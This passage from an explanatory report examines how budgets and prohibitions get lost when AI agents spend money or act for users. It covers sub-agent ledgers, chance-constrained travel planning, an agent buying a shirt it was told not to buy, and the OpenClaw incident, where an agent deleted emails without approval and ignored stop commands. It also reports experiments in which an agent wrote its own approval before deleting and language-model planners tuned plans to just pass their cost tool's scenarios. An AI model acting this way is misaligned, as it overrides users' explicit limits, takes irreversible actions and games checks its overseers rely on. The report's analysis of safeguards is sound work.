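| Equal split, 33 each | 100 | 3 | 69 |

With a budget of 60 units, the careless counter overspent in all 30 runs. The equal split didn't overspend, but it gave no sub-agent enough to start. The careful shared counter let one sub-agent work. The 37 units left after that call finished were enough for a second sub-agent, but the counter had already refused the other two. The runs were almost identical, so the 30 repetitions show how the mechanism works but don't measure how often it fails in practice.

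Part of the unused money came from cautious estimates, so better estimates leave less of it unused. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the text exactly almost eliminated the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Returning unused allowances, as the shared pool in Ye and Tan's design does, also helps, but only if other agents are still working or can try again. If the decorations agent finishes with $20 left after the cake agent has given up and can't retry, the money comes too late to buy a cake.

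Another approach is to count all spending in one place instead of dividing the money. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data a task can reveal, records every sub-agent's use in the original task's ledger, so creating more sub-agents doesn't raise the limit. A spending ledger could work the same way, like the one that let two merchants share a $100 budget. The cake agent could then spend $40 if the other agents needed only $60 between them.

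With only a shared ledger, the budget is first come, first served, so the games agent could spend $90 before anyone has bought food. The party agent can prevent this by adding a ceiling for each sub-agent, such as $60 for food, $40 for decorations and $30 for games. These add up to $130, but the ledger still stops total spending at $100. The ceilings in the Agent Identity Protocol would be useful here, since they limit the damage that one sub-agent can do while the ledger limits the total. Some money may still go to the wrong purpose, because the ceilings add up to more than the budget and don't guarantee that any sub-agent gets its full amount.

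Sub-agents can use a shared ledger only while they can reach it. Zhu and Wang prove that if two agents lose contact with each other, they can't both stay free to spend the same undivided dollar without risking an overspend. An agent that has to keep working in isolation needs its own share of the budget in advance, which the others can't use in the meantime. This is a smaller problem for online shopping, since an agent that can reach a shop can usually reach a ledger too.

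## A $2,800 trip planned by three components

A ledger can add up only known prices. Someone who asks in February for a trip in May wants a plan now, while fares are still changing. Nobody knows the total yet, so software can't simply compare it with the budget.

*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using a travel assistant with three components. One plans the itinerary, another chooses flights, a hotel and other bookings within a budget, and a third decides what to pack. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to plan and pack for four days in Lisbon within $2,800.

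Each component works well alone. *Hard Rules, Soft Preferences* (2026), which describes the packing system, reports that the system satisfied every constraint in tests on 604 trip scenarios, and a travel app already uses it. But the bookings and the itinerary's paid attractions are paid for from the same budget, and no component has data on what the others spend. The trip can therefore go over budget even if each component stays within its own limits, as with the $100 budget that two merchants checked separately.

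### A limit on an uncertain total

Dev and colleagues express the budget as a chance constraint, a rule that must hold with at least a stated probability. For the Lisbon trip, the rule is:

P(total cost ≤ $2,800) ≥ 0.9

A plan passes if its total cost has at least a 90% chance of staying within $2,800. The threshold can't be 100%, because prices in the system's cost model have no upper limit.

Chance constraints came from a similar problem with an instruction that nobody could fully obey. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the method began with planning heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but in a cold enough winter demand could exceed what the company could supply, and it had already fallen short several times. The analysts therefore knowingly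 weakened the policy into a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

### Why the parts don't add up

Suppose a trip has two costs, flights and a hotel. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $1,200 and a standard deviation of $200. Their correlation is 0.5, so the hotel tends to cost more when flights do, as in a busy holiday week.

The total has a mean of $2,400. Its variance is 200² + 200² + 2 × 0.5 × 200 × 200 = 120,000, so its standard deviation is about $346. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 1.2816 standard deviations, so the 90% bound on the total is 2,400 + 1.2816 × 346, or about $2,844.

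Two shortcuts are tempting. One is to treat the costs as independent, which removes the correlation term, reduces the standard deviation to $283 and lowers the bound to $2,762. The other is to compute a 90% bound for each cost, $1,456, and add the two to get $2,913.

| Method | 90% bound on the total | Cap of $2,800 | Cap of $2,870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint total with correlation | $2,844 | refused | permitted |
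| Costs treated as independent | $2,762 | permitted | permitted |
| Separate bounds added together | $2,913 | refused | refused |

With a cap of $2,800, the independence shortcut leads to over-permission because it puts the chance of overspending at 7.9% when it is really 12.4%. With a cap of $2,870, the real chance is 8.7%, which is acceptable, but a system that adds separate bounds refuses the trip. This over-restriction happens because flights and hotels are unlikely to both be very expensive on the same trip. The separate bounds would add up to the right figure only if the two prices always rose and fell together.

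Adding separate bounds doesn't always give a cautious total. Suppose a trip has two possible $300 surcharges, each with an 8% chance of applying. The 90% bound for each is $0, because each has a 92% chance of not applying. But if the surcharges are independent, the traveller has a 15% chance of paying at least one, so $0 is too low as a 90% bound for their total.

### How the gated method works

Dev and colleagues left the three components unchanged and built an orchestrator, a program that decides when to run each one and whether to accept its answer. For the Lisbon request, it works as follows:

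1. **Estimate the joint total.** Before planning anything, the orchestrator simulates the cost of the trip in 2,000 price scenarios. A shared demand factor moves flight, hotel and attraction prices up or down together. If the 90% bound on the total is at most $2,800, the components can work one after another.
2. **Check again after each decision.** Once the itinerary planner has chosen the attractions, their simulated costs replace the earlier estimate. Prices stay uncertain even after the orchestrator accepts a choice, because choosing a hotel doesn't fix what it will charge.
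3. **Solve jointly only what shares the tight limit.** If the bound is above $2,800, a joint solver plans the itinerary and the bookings together. It can move to a cheaper price tier, pick a lower-ranked itinerary or choose less convenient bookings. Packing uses none of the money, so it runs afterwards.
4. **Test the plan on fresh scenarios.** The orchestrator simulates the chosen plan in 2,000 new scenarios and releases it only if the cost exceeds the cap in at most 8.85% of them. The gap between 8.85% and 10% allows for luck in the new sample. If the plan fails, the orchestrator tries cheaper ones.

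The first step is the "gate". You can't tell from the wording of a request whether the limit is at risk, because $2,800 may be generous for one trip and barely enough for another. In the tests, when the budget was 10% above the minimum workable amount, at least one shared limit was tight for 88% of requests. At 50% above the minimum, this fell to 20%, and nearly all the tight limits concerned bag space.

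The fresh test corrects a problem that Smith and Winkler (2006) described for decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*. Someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the best-looking option is often one whose estimate was too favourable. Suppose three plans cost the same and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $100. On average, the plan that looks cheapest will appear $85 cheaper than it is. The orchestrator compares many plans on the same 2,000 scenarios, so it tends to choose one that did better on those scenarios than it would on others.

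If a plan is fixed in advance and its real risk is above 10%, the fresh test has at most a 5% chance of passing it. The guarantee is weaker when a plan fails and the orchestrator tries others, because it tests them all on the same second sample, so that sample helps determine which plan is chosen. The released travel plans all passed a later check. But in artificial systems with up to 20 components and many more candidate plans, up to 8% of released plans failed it until Dev and colleagues added a margin of 1%.

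### How often the simpler methods failed

The tests covered 88 trips, each to a different city. Dev and colleagues wrote 31 requests for each trip, 2,728 in total. One request asked only for an itinerary. The other 30 combined three types of request with ten budgets, which ranged from 0.7 to 2 times the trip's floor. The floor was the smallest budget for which the joint solver could find a plan that passed. Of the 2,640 requests with a budget, 1,584 had a feasible plan. The other 1,056 had budgets below the floor, so the right answer was "no plan".

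A separate program then simulated each released plan in 100,000 scenarios and rejected it if the chance of exceeding the cap was above 10%. Nobody booked the trips, so "over the limit" in these results means that the risk of overspending was too high.

The table shows what share of the 2,640 requests received each kind of plan. No method could give a valid plan for more than 60% of them, because the other 40% had no feasible plan.

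| Method | Plan over a limit | Plan within every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Components run one after another | 52% | 48% |
| Separate 90% bound for each cost | 0% | 30% |
| Gated, without the fresh test | 13% | 47% |
| Gated, with the fresh test | 0% | 60% |

Running the components one after another always produces a plan, even when no feasible plan exists, which explains much of the 52%. Where a feasible plan existed, 20.7% of the sequential plans were over the limit. The share was 67% for budgets exactly at the floor and 4.5% for budgets 25% above it. The tests deliberately concentrated on tight budgets, so these averages overstate how often ordinary users would have the problem. When Dev and colleagues weighted the results by 83 budgets that people had chosen in an earlier study, the sequential method still failed for 5.2% of requests. Where a feasible plan existed but the sequential plan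 was over a limit, the 90% bound exceeded the cap by a median of 5% and by as much as 47%.

Fixed splits did little better. Reserving 5% to 30% of the money for attractions put a plan over the limit for 40.4% to 52.9% of budgeted requests, depending on the share. With budgets up to 10% above the floor, a 5% share failed for 1% of requests and a 30% share failed for 43%, presumably because the larger share left too little for flights and hotels. The party's sub-agents had similar trouble with fixed allowances, even when prices were known. Splitting the budget equally by day is no safer, since *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) found that the departure and return days typically use 40–50% of the total.

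Of the plans released using the independence shortcut from the worked example, 92% were over the limit, as was every plan released using a single estimated price for each item. These rates are so high because the planner spends any money that appears to be left over on convenience. If the bound is slightly too low, the planner chooses a slightly better hotel, which takes the trip over the real limit.

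Without the fresh test, 22% of the gated system's released plans failed. Of the plans whose estimated bound was within 0.5% of the cap, 81% failed, compared with 21% of those between 0.5% and 2% below it and none of those further below. A 2% safety margin therefore worked as well as the fresh test. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 90% didn't help, because the planner then chose plans just inside the stricter boundary, and 25% of them failed.

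The gated method found a plan for every request where an exhaustive search of the same options found one, and its plans scored on average only 0.0067 below the best available on a quality scale from 0 to 1. It took a median of 1.66 seconds, compared with 2.04 when the system always solved everything jointly. For people with comfortable budgets, a simpler method that runs the components in sequence and repairs the plan only if a check fails was about as fast.

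### Correct parsing, then language models in charge

A language model could also take over the first step of this system, reading the request, or the last, choosing the plan. Dev and colleagues tested each separately.

To test the reading stage, the researchers wrote 300 requests with known correct answers. A parser based on fixed patterns handled 69% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone handled 70%. Claude misread which outputs the user wanted in 40% of requests, though some of those errors must have been harmless given its 70% success rate. When a request needed a clarifying question, Claude guessed a value and went ahead 15% of the time. A hybrid parser succeeded on 97% of requests and never invented a value. In the hybrid, a language model extracts the details, the system traces each value back to the user's words, and the pattern parser cross-checks the result. Real users may write less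 predictably than the researchers did, but the hybrid should rarely misread a figure such as "$2,800".

For planning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each answered 260 requests covering 20 of the trips. They received each request in structured form, along with the 90% rule, so they couldn't fail by misreading the traveller's words. They had tools for opening hours, travel times, itineraries, bookings, packing and cost estimates, and each could take up to 40 turns before submitting a plan or reporting that none existed.

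| Orchestrator | Released plans over the money limit | Released plans that broke an itinerary rule | Feasible requests given a valid plan | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 12% | 69% | 77 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 12% | 67% | 84 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 8% | 61% | 278 s |
| Components in sequence | 43% | 0% | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Gated system | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.4 s |

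The models failed even though they took the budget into account. Below the floor, they correctly answered "no plan" for 95% of requests, which the sequential method never did. Their plans were also rarely far over the limit. For more than half of them, the actual chance of overspending was between 9% and 11%, and the median among those over the 10% limit was 10.3%, a difference no traveller would notice. Visits that overlap or fall outside opening hours matter more in practice.

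The models had tuned their plans to stay just under 10% on the scenarios their cost tool used. A verifier that checked the plans and returned failures for revision barely helped, because it used the same 2,000 scenarios. With the verifier, the share of plans over the money limit was 15% for Claude, 19% for GPT and 28% for Gemini.

Applying the gated system's fresh test to the models' plans removed the overruns, but left valid plans for only 32–41% of the feasible requests. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the test requires a risk of at most 8.85% in the new sample, while the models were working to a 10% rule and could not revise rejected plans. Telling them to aim for 8% might have prevented many of the rejections, but nobody has tried it.

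The cost tool also did much of the difficult estimating. *BAGEN* (2026) tested how well five frontier models could estimate budget use during a task, and found that their estimates were too optimistic and that they were slow to detect when a task was going to fail. When the three travel models had to write a plan in one reply without tools, they produced one for almost every request, feasible or not, and every plan named places or bookings that weren't in the catalogues.

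A budget is much easier to keep when prices are known. *TriFlow* (2025) combines planning agents with a validator. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark whose prices come from a database, its plans met the budget more than 95% of the time. In the Lisbon case, prices are only expected, so a planner can add them up correctly and still misjudge the risk of going over budget.

### When the price model is wrong

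The prices in these tests were synthetic. Dev and colleagues based them on estimated low, middle and high prices for 99 US destinations and checked them against public sources, but no released plan has a real bill to compare with its estimate. The program that validated the plans used the same cost model, so it could detect an unrepresentative sample but not wrong assumptions about prices.

To test the assumptions, they recalculated the risks with prices that varied more than in the model. When prices spread 25% wider, only 0.7% of the gated system's plans stayed within the 10% limit. When prices moved together more strongly than in the model, 18% did. Solving jointly every time didn't help, nor did repairing plans afterwards, because both methods relied on the same model.

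Despite the 0.7% figure, most of the trips would still cost less than the cap. In the example with flights and a hotel, a plan exactly at the 90% bound has a 10% chance of exceeding its cap, which rises to about 15% if the standard deviation is 25% larger. Almost all the plans fail the test because the planner uses up the available money and leaves each plan so close to the permitted risk that a modest increase in the standard deviation puts it over.

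Real cost estimates do go wrong in this direction. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* explains that a public project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 estimate. About half of these estimates should therefore fall as planning becomes more detailed, but the department reports that they usually rise, probably because they are too optimistic or leave out some risks. A travel company could correct a faulty model by comparing its predictions with customers' final bills, but not by running more scenarios from it.

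### Did the traveller mean "90% likely"?

The traveller said "within $2,800". The 90% came from the system's designers, so even a perfect parser wouldn't have found it in the request. It nevertheless has a large effect on what the traveller gets. If the total has a standard deviation of $346, as in the worked example, the trips that fit a $2,800 cap depend on the required confidence:

| Required chance of staying within $2,800 | Highest average cost of an acceptable trip |
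|---|---|
| 50% | $2,800 |
| 80% | $2,508 |
| 90% | $2,356 |
| 99% | $1,994 |

The same words can therefore lead to trips whose average costs differ by about $800. In a run of the gated system without the fresh test, the share of budgeted requests that received a plan fell from 80% to 23% when the required confidence rose from 80% to 99%.

One three-day trip to Virginia Beach had a cap of $1,789. Running the components in sequence produced a plan with a quality score of 0.58, but its 90% bound was $1,838, $49 over the cap. The best plan within the cap scored only 0.19. Many travellers would risk an extra $49 for a much better trip, but someone with exactly $1,789 in the bank wouldn't. Even an exact budget can be firm or flexible, which is the same ambiguity that made "around 300 yuan" hard to interpret.

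The 90% rule also doesn't limit the size of an overrun. A trip with a 10% chance of going over budget passes whether the excess would be $20 or $1,500. For every plan the gated system released in the tests, the average overrun across all scenarios was at most 1.6% of the cap, so extreme overruns were evidently rare or unlikely. But the rule doesn't prevent them, and a traveller whose card will be declined above $2,800 would want to know about them.

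Public agencies avoid part of this ambiguity by stating the confidence level with the budget. The Australian Department of Finance requires a P50 estimate at the first stage of approval and a P80 estimate at the second. It doesn't require P100 because that would need an impractically large reserve. Transport for NSW's *Towards Zero Safer Roads Project Cost Estimation Tool FAQs* uses P90, the same level as the travel system. The agency expects to spend the P50 estimate, and if a project uses up the reserve in it, the applicant has to request access to the additional money in the P90 estimate.

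*The influence of budgets on consumer spending* (Lukas and Howard, 2023) used data from a British finance app, a field experiment in Canada and spending diaries in the US. It found that people set wildly optimistic budgets and generally overspent them, but that setting a budget still reduced spending, even six months later. Some people who say "$2,800" may therefore be naming a target they will probably miss, and a 90% rule would deny them trips they would have accepted. But guessing a lower confidence level isn't a good solution either, because an assistant that treats every budget as flexible could take away the restraint that made the budget useful.

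The assistant could ask about the risk in plain terms: "This trip will probably cost about $2,350, with a one in ten chance of going over $2,800. Is that all right?" Most people can answer that without knowing what a chance constraint is. They also learn the expected cost, which they couldn't tell from the cap alone.

When no plan fits, the system by Dev and colleagues already gives the traveller a similar choice. It looks for the smallest budget increase, cut in trip length or change of month that would make a plan possible. For budgets 5% below the floor, 56% of its answers offered all three options. For budgets 30% below, 67% could offer only a larger budget, and the median increase was 43%.

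An assistant that also makes the bookings knows each actual price when it pays, so a ledger can keep its total purchases within $2,800. The ledger can't limit what the traveller spends separately on meals or taxis. And if the hotel's price rises after the assistant has bought a non-refundable flight, the traveller may end up with a flight and no room, like the furniture buyer with a desk and no chair. The 90% rule is still useful for choosing a trip the traveller can probably afford to complete. Reserving a refundable hotel room before buying the flight reduces the remaining risk, because the assistant can cancel the room if the fare rises too far.

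## Restrictions that stay in words: a forbidden purchase and a deleted inbox

An instruction like "don't buy it" may never reach the payment system, whereas a budget usually does in some form, even if it ends up limiting the wrong thing. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a person who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one, but the agent orders one anyway.

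### Three accurate records of a forbidden purchase

When the person disputes the charge, three companies look up what happened:

| Company | What its record contains | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | the instruction not to buy | a link between the instruction and the charge |
| Retailer | an order placed through the customer's account | the instruction |
| Payment service | the charge | the instruction |

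Every record may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

The agent could order the shirt because it had an access token. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. The person approves the access once, and the application receives a token that it presents whenever it uses the account. The customer in Luitel's example may have approved the access weeks earlier, and it may cover checkout as well as search. The retailer can tell from a valid token that the customer gave the application access, but not what the customer wants today.

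For this task, the principal would accept searches but no purchases, while the system permits everything the token covers. This is over-permission, and the specification loss is the whole ban. The loss occurred because nobody had translated the ban into a rule that the retailer could check, not because someone had translated it badly.

A token that allows searching but not checkout would have stopped the order. OAuth supports such limits, called scopes, but the retailer has to offer them and the agent provider has to request the right one for each task. If someone's agent also reorders cat food every month, it needs a token that allows checkout, and it may still have that token when the person asks about a shirt.

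### Carrying the instruction to the checkout

Luitel proposes a chain of evidence that runs from the person's words to the purchase:

1. **Keep the words beside the rule.** The agent provider stores the original request and turns it into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, these could be a 15-minute search, no purchase, and no passing of purchasing power to another agent. The user sees and approves this version before the agent starts.
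2. **Sign an authorization record.** The provider's digital signature ties the limits to the user's account, the particular agent and the task.
3. **Attach a task reference.** This is a label for one job that travels with each request and appears in every company's records. It grants no authority and contains no name or account number. Even a random label can link a person's activity across companies, so it should expire quickly.
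4. **Check the rule at checkout.** The retailer compares the order with the signed limits. "No purchase" blocks the order even though the token would allow it.
5. **Record the decision.** Each company keeps a record in which later changes are detectable, and the user gets a plain receipt, for example that the agent attempted checkout and the retailer blocked it.

Keeping the original words beside the rule helps with errors that a signature can't reveal. If the provider mistakenly turned the request into "spend up to $30", the user might notice before approving the rule. If not, an investigator could compare the two versions later.

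Only the check at checkout prevents the purchase, and it works only if the retailer requires the signed record. Otherwise, an agent that presents just the old token would get the shirt as before. The two merchants who shared one $100 budget had a similar weakness, since a payment missing from their records made the next one easier to approve. To close this gap, retailers would have to refuse agents' orders that lack the record. Many may be reluctant, since most orders with a valid token are presumably ones the customer wants.

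Parts of this chain already exist. Engineers use similar labels to follow one operation through several services, and AP2's signed mandates can show what limits a user approved, though Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence. *Who authorizes the request*, a set of slides for a meeting of the internet standards group IETF, proposes that software sign a statement of the user's consent, which a service could check before carrying out a high-impact action. The US standards institute NIST is also working on agent identity and permission, but its draft plan starts with agents inside organisations. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent contacting a retailer, for possible later work.

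### What a signature proves

In March 2026 Mastercard published a draft specification, developed with Google, for signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), payment systems verify the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, while the product's name, brand, colour and size provide "informational context".

Suppose a person asks for a blue shirt in size M, for under $30, from a particular shop. The agent buys a red one in XL from that shop for $28:

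| Part of the request | How the system treats it | Result for the red XL shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 | enforced | passes |
| From this shop | enforced | passes |
| Blue | information | not checked |
| Size M | information | not checked |

Mastercard's announcement of the system, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), lists buying "a specific item in the right size" among the tasks people might delegate. The record can preserve that request, but the recorded size won't by itself stop a purchase.

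Enforcing such details automatically could block the right shirt, because one shop may call "navy" what another calls "blue". One of Sapien's policies failed over a similarly small difference in a hotel's name. Mastercard does let users limit an order to a list of allowed items. This could help if a shop gives every size and colour its own product number, but the agent would have to find the product before the user signed. The informational fields may still help with a refund, because they let the user show that the request was for a blue shirt in M, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes.

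Mastercard's draft has two modes, which would handle "find it but don't buy it" differently. In immediate mode, the user reviews the final order and signs a permission that lasts about 15 minutes. An agent that is only searching never gets that signature, so it can't use this system to buy the shirt. In autonomous mode, the user signs limits in advance, and the permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. A permission signed three weeks ago for purchases under $30 at the same shop wouldn't include today's ban, so buying the shirt could pass every check unless someone has withdrawn that permission. The problem with the weeks-old OAuth token can therefore recur with a signed permission, although the limits on amount and merchant reduce the possible damage.

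A signature also can't correct a rule that was wrong when the user signed it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) write that a secure deployment must show the user the mandate's real contents and enforce the constraints the user approved. But they state that the enforcement requirement doesn't assume those constraints faithfully represent the user's intent. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that the mandate matches that intent if someone has manipulated the information that shaped it.

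Checking the signature and the limits is verification. Validation happens mainly when the user reads the proposed mandate. A user who asked only for a search can easily spot a problem then, because any request to approve a purchase is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### The agent that emptied an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenClaw, which was running on Yue's Mac mini, started deleting emails without approval.

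Yue's screenshots show OpenClaw running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

Accounts of the damage differ. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. In a message to Yue afterwards, OpenClaw wrote that it had trashed or archived "hundreds" of emails, which fits the commands in the screenshots better than Crawford's account does.

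Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the instruction was lost in the process. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Compaction makes room by replacing older text with a summary. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the program does this automatically when a session nears the limit, and keeps recent messages intact. Yue's instruction came before the inbox's contents, so it was probably among the older text. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, where there was much less text to summarise.

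This explanation is plausible, but Yue hadn't fully worked out the cause. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had beforehand deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. One she missed might have contributed.

OpenClaw's own account seems to contradict the explanation, but a language model's description of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered the instruction not to act, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer even if the summary had left the instruction out.

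Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new messages telling it to stop. Commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which is the word "stop" on its own. Yue had written "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the commenters are right, the extra words may have led the software to pass these messages to the model to interpret instead of enforcing them as commands.

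### Re-creating the deletion

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

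Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with slightly different wording, for 100 sessions:

| Condition | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction | 100 | 30 |
| – the summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 |
| – the summary lost the rule | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 100 | 13 |

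Agents deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary left out the rule and in 8% of those where it kept the rule. The 8% figure is rough because those 25 sessions came from only five summaries, but the difference supports Yue's explanation. In 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, so someone who tests such an agent a few times could easily miss the problem.

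Repeating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still far from safe. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. These agents could see the rule and didn't follow it, so better summaries wouldn't have prevented the deletions. The deletion tool did not check for approval.

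### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues also tested summarisers on rules about other matters, such as privacy and the format of answers. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran a separate study with stronger models on long programming and research tasks, and examined real coding sessions. Their results vary widely:

| Study | What the summariser had to keep | Share kept |
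|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 test rules, inserted into long sessions | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 rules that people had written in software requests | at most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues | 3 rules against cheating, first summary | about 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | the same 3 rules, tenth summary | about 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

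The gap between 17% and 81% comes partly from the test conditions. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models and stated each rule once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text. The summaries they measured usually had fewer than 900 tokens and were only slightly longer for sessions of 100,000 tokens than for sessions of 10,000, so longer sessions left less room for each detail. In the tool-use tests, about 90% of rules survived when the session had only 10,000 tokens.

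The 81% is also an average over very different kinds of instructions. In the real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of instructions about what features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An instruction like "don't action until I tell you to" belongs to the last two groups.

Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can finish the job without remembering the prohibition, though perhaps not correctly. It can also recover much of what a summary leaves out by rereading its own files, since a half-built feature is evidence that someone wanted it. But a folder the agent has left alone contains no sign that the user told it to stay out. This also makes the loss hard to notice. Forcing compaction earlier hardly changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and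 GPT-5.4, and those scores don't necessarily measure whether the agent still has its rules.

Losses accumulate because each new summary draws on the previous one. On the programming tasks, the average number of missing rules, out of three, rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. The prompt had explicitly asked every model to keep the user's constraints, but Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Newer models may well do better.

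A rule's absence from a summary doesn't prove that compaction caused a violation. In these programming runs, cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary. The inbox experiment is better evidence that compaction causes harm because no deletions happened before compaction.

### Keeping the user's words out of the summary

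Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. With one of the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested, 36% of rules survived when they came at the start of a tool-use session and 80% when they came at the end. Calling a rule important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule also helped, but repeating it more than about ten times added little.

Keeping the rules separate from the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each of the user's messages as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a register, which the software attached to the summary after compaction. This method retained 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions, compared with about 54% using the summary alone. Each question had only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

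The register stores a short restatement of each rule with a passage from the user's message as evidence. Luitel's authorization record similarly pairs words with a rule so that someone can check one against the other.

It might still miss a ban on buying one shirt. The small model had instructions to record a rule only if it would clearly still apply when the user moved on to something unrelated, and to skip instructions about the current task. "Never send emails on my behalf" meets that test, but "Find me a shirt, but do not buy it" arguably doesn't, nor does an instruction about one inbox. A register for agents that shop or delete things would also need to keep temporary bans and remove them when the task ends.

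Whether rules survive seems to depend on whether the software protects the user's own messages from both cutting and rewriting. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that rewriting the conversation, not shortening it, causes rules to disappear, citing a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But that study measured how many programming problems agents solved, and Salle and colleagues note that both methods kept the original request in full. Shortening alone can lose rules. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns of a session, with no rewriting, almost none of the rules from the start survived.

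OpenClaw wrote Yue's rule into its memory file after the incident. That file survives compaction, so the rule would probably be available next time. But it is still text that the model has to read and follow, and in the inbox experiment, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was repeated.

### A company boundary and a memory limit

The ban on buying never got from the agent provider to the retailer. Yue says her rule was lost within a single agent, between one part of the job and the next.

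| | Shirt | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction was missing | in the retailer's checks | in the agent's summary, on Yue's account |
| Where the original words remained | in the provider's records | in Yue's chat messages |
| What the agent could still do | buy through the customer's account | delete emails |
| What would keep the instruction available | a signed record that reaches the retailer | a register or file outside the summary |
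| What would block the action | a check at checkout | a check before deletion |

Neither way of keeping the instruction available replaces the other. Even if the shopping agent has perfect memory, it can misread the request, and the retailer still has nothing to check. If the retailer enforces the signed record, the order fails, though the agent may still forget that it was only supposed to search. Both problems can occur together on a long shopping task, when the agent's summary drops the ban and the retailer never had it.

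In both cases the agent had more access than the task required. Searching for a shirt doesn't require access to checkout, and suggesting deletions requires only permission to read emails. If the mail service had given OpenClaw read-only access, OpenClaw would still have tried to delete emails after losing the instruction, but the service would have blocked it.

Yue's instruction is harder to enforce than a plain ban because it ends when Yue gives permission. The enforcement point therefore needs a record of whether Yue has given approval and which emails it covers. Asking about hundreds of emails one by one would probably teach the user to click "yes" without reading, so one approval for a listed batch seems better. The approval also has to come from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a confirmation screen in the mail app. In the inbox experiment, an agent wrote its own approval,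 which would have passed any check that accepted approving text from anywhere in the conversation.

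## Written rules turned into access policies by a language model

Checking each of an agent's actions before it happens requires rules that software can evaluate. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that uses a language model to write these rules. A company describes in English what its agents may do, and the service produces a policy, a set of rules that software applies to each action. The service, called Policy, is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. It left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

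### From a sentence to a blocked tool call

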